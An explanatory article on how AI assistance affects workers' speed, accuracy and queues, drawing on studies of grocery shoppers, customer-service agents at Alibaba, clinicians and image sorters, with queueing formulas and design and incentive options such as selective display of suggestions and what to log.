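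Access made shoppers 3.29% faster and reduced refunds by 3.83%, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* reports. The time saved per shopping trip, which usually covers one to three orders, depended on the circumstances:

| Shopping trip | Time saved by access |
|---|---|
| Fewer product categories | 35 seconds |
| More product categories | 88 seconds |
| Lower workload | 34 seconds |
| High workload | 105 seconds |

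Without the tool, trips with many product categories took about 107 seconds longer than trips with fewer, after adjustment for the number of items and orders. The tool removed about half of this extra time. Trips with more categories plausibly take longer because workers have to cross the store to find items such as saffron, candles and cat litter.

The result for workload is harder to interpret because shoppers with a high workload may also be more practised. They were 84 seconds faster even without the tool. When Knight and colleagues split shoppers by experience, the more experienced half saved about 134 seconds per trip with the tool, while the less experienced half became 23 seconds slower. The pattern is reversed in customer service, where newer agents gain more. A chat assistant can supply the words a new agent lacks, but a new shopper with a map may still have to search the shelf.

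These are the effects of having access to the route. Shoppers could choose whether to switch it on, and had to calibrate their phones at the start of the trip to do so. The same shopper was about 93 seconds faster on trips when she switched it on than on trips when she didn't. Knight and colleagues suspect that this understates the benefit, because people may use the route mainly in stores they don't know.

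They tried to correct for this using technical faults. A shopper whose phone failed to calibrate on one trip was less likely to switch on the route on the next, for reasons unrelated to the new order. This method gives an estimated saving of 137 seconds, but small errors could change that figure a lot. A fault lowered the chance of using the route by only 1.7 percentage points, so the estimate implies that shoppers were about 137 × 0.017 = 2.3 seconds slower on the trip after a fault. A bad phone connection could easily slow a shopper by that much in other ways, and Knight and colleagues warn that faulty devices could make the estimate too high.

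In an earlier version of the research, *The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers*, Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine (2023) reported that picking times rose because shoppers took longer to consult the more complex routing guidance. Less experienced shoppers used the guidance most. In the published version, less experienced shoppers still slowed down, but there was no slowdown on average.

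### Why faster cases can mean longer waits

So far, the question has been how long a case takes once someone is working on it. Customers also care about how long they wait before that. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory for a single worker who handles one case at a time, with customers arriving at random:

W = λE[S²] ÷ (2(1 − ρ))

W is the average wait before work on a case begins, λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, and S is the time a case takes. ρ, the share of time the worker is busy, equals λ times the average of S. The formula uses E[S²], the average of the squared times, so long cases add much more to the wait than short ones. This is because more cases arrive during a long case, and each of them waits longer.

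Suppose an agent needs exactly ten minutes for every case and a new customer arrives every 20 minutes on average. The average squared time is 100, and customers wait an average of 5 minutes. With an AI assistant, nine cases in ten take her five minutes, but the tenth takes 45 because she has to repair a mistake. Her average time per case falls to nine minutes, but the average squared time rises to 225, so the average wait doubles to about 10 minutes.

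The example in *Queue & AI* is similar. Manual tasks take an hour on average and vary little. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and in 15% of tasks an error slips through and causes more work later, about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean falls to 0.85 hours. But the variance, measured relative to the square of the mean, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. Since

E[S²] = mean² × (1 + relative variance)

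the average squared time is 1² × 1.10 = 1.10 for manual work and 0.85² × 2.25 ≈ 1.63 with AI. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following waits:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait with manual work | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

The waits with and without AI are equal at about 0.76 tasks per hour. AI lengthens the wait at lower rates and shortens it at higher ones, where the manual worker is so close to her limit that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the occasional long repair. If the only aim is to shorten waits, this supports using AI in busy periods, as many of Alibaba's agents say they do. The comparison doesn't include any harm that the errors do to customers.

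The effect is also milder than it looks, because these waits do not include the task itself, which is nine minutes shorter with AI. In this example, AI mostly moves time from the task to the queue. At 0.5 tasks per hour, waiting and work together take about 93 minutes with or without AI, and the total is never more than about a minute longer with AI at any arrival rate.

Unlike in the model, Taobao's agents have several chats open at once, and many agents serve the same stream of customers, so one long case does not hold up everyone behind it. The formula can show the direction of the effect there, but not its size in minutes. Alibaba's results give no sign of extra repair work on average, since repeat contacts did not change. But Ni and colleagues report averages, and queue length also depends on how much chat times vary. They could calculate that variation from the times they already have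 for each chat.

Bartolucci and Vivo also consider workers who use AI for only some tasks. If the tasks are all alike, mixing AI and manual work is never better than using the better of the two for every task. At 0.5 tasks per hour, using AI for a random half of the tasks gives a wait of 38 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for manual work alone and 42 minutes for AI alone.

They note that this changes when some tasks suit AI better than others. Suppose errors slip through 5% of the time in half of the tasks and 25% of the time in the rest, and the worker can tell which tasks are which. She uses AI for the safer half and does the rest by hand, at the same speed as before. The wait falls to 23 minutes, although she uses AI as often as the worker who chooses at random.

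## What can employers and designers change?

Many workers, unlike the one in the last example, don't know which tasks suit the AI. Designers could make part of that choice for them by withholding suggestions that are unlikely to help. They can also make suggestions quicker to check, or ask for the worker's own answer before showing the AI's. Employers can change what they measure and pay for, or let the AI handle some cases alone. Several of these changes take workers' time, which is scarcest in busy hours.

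### Showing fewer suggestions

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, derive a rule for when software should show advice. For each case x, they estimate

value of showing = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the chance that a person makes a mistake without the advice and r₁ is the chance that she makes one with it. The software shows advice only where this value is positive. If it may show advice only a limited number of times, it picks the cases with the highest values.

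The rule was tested on records of past decisions. People sorting legitimate emails from fraudulent ones were right 79% of the time alone and 76% of the time when they saw an AI's prediction. Under the rule, which showed predictions for at most 30% of the emails, accuracy was about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed predictions for emails that were hard for a model to classify, never did better than showing none. An AI's prediction may not help with a case that the worker finds hard.

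The rule's advantage was smaller on noisy images, where advice was useful in most cases. Accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% with advice on every image and at best 86% under the rule.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people in total. For some participants, the software chose when to show advice, while others decided when to ask for it. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the software chose and 77% when they decided themselves. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a significant difference. Participants followed 96% of the email predictions they had asked for but only 85% of those that appeared unrequested. If they had followed every unrequested prediction, accuracy in that group would have been 85% rather than 82%. Neither study had a group that always saw advice, so the evidence that showing less advice is better than always showing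 it comes from the past records.

The rule doesn't count reading time. In the earlier worked cases, an error was as bad as losing 600 seconds in a quiet hour. A suggestion that takes ten seconds to read and saves no work is therefore worth showing only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 10 ÷ 600, or 1.7 percentage points. If a second is worth twice as much in a busy hour, the threshold is 3.3 points. The software should show fewer suggestions of this kind when there is a queue, but keep showing those that save the worker time. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that weighs benefits against drawbacks in this way and also considers how likely the particular worker is to accept its advice.

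Some workers may also accept advice more often if they don't get it every time. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI gave one group no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% of the time if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

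The confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent. Their acceptance of its advice didn't rise much over the session, but acceptance fell among those who received advice every time. Part of the difference may be because the AI recommended an alternative to the second group in cases where it was silent for the first, even when a person's first choice was equally good. Such advice is tiresome to read, though Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who faced more disagreement from the AI later accepted less of its advice.

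It is not always better for confident workers to accept more suggestions. At Alibaba, the highest-rated agents seem to have done slightly worse work with the AI assistant, so an employer might show such workers fewer suggestions.

Repeated prompts are an obvious candidate for removal, since primary-care clinicians who had already overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described recognising familiar alerts by their titles or colours and dismissing them unread. Some became more careful after a mistake but later slipped back into the habit, so a training session alone may not help for long. Doctors also tended to dismiss alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it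 for another reason. But some found an alert useful as a nudge even when they dismissed it quickly, so removing repeats could also remove some useful nudges.

Better timing raised acceptance of AI suggestions in a programming tool. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without delay, 15.4% with fixed delays and 18.6% with delays that adapted to the developer's behaviour. The three versions ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

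A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean workers get more help. If a developer accepts 5 of 100 suggestions and the tool stops showing 70 that she would have rejected, her rate rises to 17%. She writes the same code as before and has 70 fewer suggestions to read.

### Making suggestions quicker to check

In the complex dispute from the earlier worked cases, checking a suggestion takes 120 seconds, and the agent stops checking when the value of her time rises by about 9%. If a better display halves the checking time, the two options cost the same where

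60w + 60 = 10w + 180, so w = 2.4

She would then keep checking until her time was worth 2.4 times as much as in a quiet hour. Of the measures in this section, quicker checking suits busy periods best because it both saves time and reduces errors.

Links to the source record are a common way to speed up checking. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) points out that citations usually lead to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, which professionals may not have time to search. Readers may also treat the presence of a citation as proof. The alternative is to display the exact words that support each claim. In the kettle example, the agent would see the line of the order record listing a replacement beside the message about a refund. The paper evaluates how well AI models supply such quotations, not how often workers would read them. Like links, quotations can't reveal omissions.

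Confidence scores could help workers decide which suggestions to check. Suppose the software marks 40 of 100 suggestions in complex disputes as doubtful, and these include 24 of the 30 wrong ones. If checking catches two-thirds of wrong suggestions, the agent prevents 16 errors by checking only the doubtful ones, spending 275 seconds per error prevented. Checking all 100 prevents 20 errors but takes 550 seconds for each. If scores were no lower for wrong suggestions than for right ones, using them to choose which suggestions to check would not reduce the time spent per error prevented.

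*First Impressions* (2026) cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying a model's confidence scores helped people adjust their trust. But explaining the model's uncertainty may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, with or without an explanation.

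The layout of an explanation affects how quickly people act, too. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, found that people acted sooner with structured explanations than with unstructured ones. They also accepted more recommendations when a structured explanation was always visible. Higher acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement, because a neat explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

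### Asking for the worker's answer first

Asking workers for their own answer before showing them the AI's suggestion can limit over-reliance under time pressure, as in the alien-medicine puzzles. However, they then have to do the work the suggestion might have saved them.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) gives an idea of how much time workers spend reconsidering their answers. Almog hired 450 freelance workers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and showed them an AI's answer after they had given their own. In the comparison group, workers took 21 seconds on average to give a first answer and were right 55% of the time. When the AI disagreed, as it did on about 47% of images, they took another ten seconds to decide. Overall, they spent about 26 seconds per image and reached a final accuracy of 79%. Five extra seconds is a short delay for such an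 improvement over working alone, but showing the AI's answer second saves no time. It would suit an agent badly if she has a queue of customers and needs five minutes to read a dispute.

This order lets the worker know how sure she is before she sees the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual reasoning puzzles adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. Relying on the AI in this way reduces errors if people are more often right when they are confident.

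The design requires little extra effort where workers already have to record their own view, as clinicians in Nairobi do before AI Consult comments on their notes. A customer-service agent could take a few seconds to choose the type of issue from a menu before the suggestion appears. Her employer could also ask for a full first answer only in quiet hours, or in a small random sample of cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a more expensive arrangement, in which a worker and an AI answer independently and a second worker decides if they disagree. With two possible answers, independent errors and workers who are right with probability h, the accuracy is

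h·q + h(1 − q)·h + (1 − h)q·h

where q is the AI's accuracy. If workers are right 92% of the time and the AI 85%, this gives 97.2%, so the error rate is 2.8%. The selective worker in the earlier example had an error rate of 5.3%. A second worker has to look at about 21% of cases, however, which is a lot at peak hours.

For new workers who are right only 70% of the time, the same arrangement gives 84.7% accuracy, and they would do just as well by accepting every suggestion. The arrangement also fails when the worker and the AI make the same mistake, because they then agree and nobody calls the second worker.

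### What managers see and reward

To learn whether workers choose well when to follow the AI, employers have to record when workers follow it, but workers may behave differently if they know who sees the record. Almog tested this in the image-sorting job. He told all workers that a human-resources specialist would score them and that the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

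Workers whose reliance was visible changed their answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for other workers, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They were no better at choosing when to follow the AI, and their accuracy was lower by about as much as if they had ignored some of its recommendations at random.

They did this even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this made no difference.

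The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of them to score other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate workers.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty distorts decisions. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy. If evaluators penalize each switch, her best threshold is the AI's accuracy minus the penalty, measured in correct answers. The AI was right 85% of the time, and the workers who acted as evaluators deducted about 0.36 of a correct answer per switch. A worker who expected that penalty should keep her own answer whenever she was more than 49% sure of it.

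A reward for using the AI also lowers accuracy in this model, because it leads workers to switch to the AI's answer when their own is more likely to be right. Acceptance targets therefore don't fix under-reliance. An employer could instead give managers figures for whole teams and keep individual acceptance rates out of performance reviews. Nobody in Almog's experiment was more accurate than the AI when working alone, so making reliance visible might do less harm, or even some good, where workers are more accurate than the AI.

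Paying for accuracy is a more direct approach, but the evidence is mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying people for correct answers made them more accurate when they had AI advice, because they overrode it more often. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people tended to defer to wrong advice more when the stakes were higher. Those who took longer to decide rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice, so the extra time seems to have made them less accepting in general and not clearly more selective.

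Speed targets discourage checking, and a limit on each case can rule out checks that an average target would allow. Suppose an agent spends 8 seconds on each of 80 simple cases and 120 seconds checking each of 20 complex ones, an average of 30.4 seconds. A limit of 60 seconds per case would rule out all of the checks, while an average target of 31 seconds would allow them all. With an average target of 20 seconds, the agent would have time to check only ten of the complex cases. An employer who sets an average target should therefore raise it when the share of complex cases rises. Pay per completed chat also discourages checking, unless the quality bonus is large enough to make an error expensive.

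*Home-Tutoring Services Assisted with Technology* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason not to reward use for its own sake. Some tutors were randomly given AI-generated diagnoses of what their students needed to learn, and the students' academic results improved. But some tutors avoided the diagnoses ("AI aversion"), and unforeseen difficulties in using the tool ("technology overload") affected how much the diagnoses helped. Tutors who brought in a lot of revenue relied heavily on the AI, yet it did little for their students. A usage target would have rewarded these tutors and put pressure on others who may have been struggling with the software. Kim and colleagues advise firms to consider such difficulties before encouraging employees to use a tool.

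### Letting the AI handle whole chats

In Alibaba's second experiment, in August 2024, an AI agent wrote to customers itself in some chats. Of 647 workers, 302 supervised the AI agent in standard chats and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without it. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from that month, of which 5.8% were standard enough for the AI to handle.

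Average chat length fell by about 3% among the supervising workers, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Within these averages, standard chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. The chats left to people became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

The smaller improvement saved more time in total because it applied to 94% of chats. By a rough calculation, nearly two-thirds of the time saved came from the chats that people handled themselves. Workers with the AI agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things.

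Software monitored the AI's chats and called in the worker if it detected a request beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation) or a frustrated or sceptical customer (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats handled by workers without the AI agent.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Chat length | Customer returns within seven days | Rating |
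|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | no change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | no change | no change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (not significant) | −0.52 |

The changes in length given here differ from the published figures because Wang and colleagues read logarithmic estimates as percentages. For example, they reported 64.6% for the chats that the AI finished alone.

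Workers could rescue an escalated chat when the AI lacked the ability to solve the problem, but they got much lower ratings when the customer was frustrated. Wang and colleagues think workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers because they saw little hope of success. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 10.0 when the AI couldn't solve the problem, but that difference is small for such a large gap in ratings.

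The comparison also makes the rescues look worse than they were, because every emotional escalation involves a customer who became unhappy, while many customers in the matched chats stayed calm. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, but nobody can know which customers in the matched chats would have become angry with an AI.

That problem doesn't explain the low ratings of chats that the AI finished alone, because these went smoothly enough not to trigger an alarm. Weighted by number, these chats account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Customers in these chats returned no more often than others, so the AI apparently solved their problems about as well as a person would. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's communication style lowered the ratings. Current models are far more capable than the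 one Alibaba used in 2024, but better problem-solving alone might not have raised these ratings.

Earlier intervention may help with frustrated customers. Emotional escalations came late in the chat, while workers who acted on their own judgement stepped in sooner and lost less. The employer could set the monitoring software to react earlier, but this would cause more interruptions. In a tutoring trial by Google and Eedi Labs, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies to students. Such reviews can catch bad replies before they annoy anybody, but they bring back the work of checking.

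Alibaba could also appoint specialists to supervise the AI. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal with angry customers all day and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that such workers should have extra training, incentives and recognition. The improvement in the chats left to people came from workers who also supervised the AI, so it might disappear if specialists took over the supervision.

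Pay may also be part of the problem. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle, but their pay for standard chats apparently depended only on how many they handled. They had a financial reason to focus on the chats with the bonus, which may have contributed both to the better ratings on those chats and to the weak rescues.

### What to log

A firm can learn whether any of these changes works by counting four outcomes separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. This requires experienced staff to do a blind review of a random sample of suggestions, including those that workers ignored.

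The sample doesn't have to be huge. If workers accept about 20% of wrong suggestions, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 wrong suggestions. If the assistant is right 85% of the time, reviewers would have to judge about 1,600 cases to find that many, and twice as many to compare busy and quiet hours. During training, a firm can plant errors instead of searching for real ones. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did this with students, who judged four sound and four flawed suggestions for improving their writing.

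Withholding the suggestion in a small random share of cases would also show how workers do without it, which the selective-display rule requires. For each case, the log should contain:

- whether the software showed a suggestion or withheld it at random
- whether the worker used it unchanged, edited it or ignored it, and how long she took
- whether the suggestion later turned out to be right or wrong
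- how many customers or patients were waiting at that moment
- how many cases the worker had open
- the type of case and the number of earlier contacts
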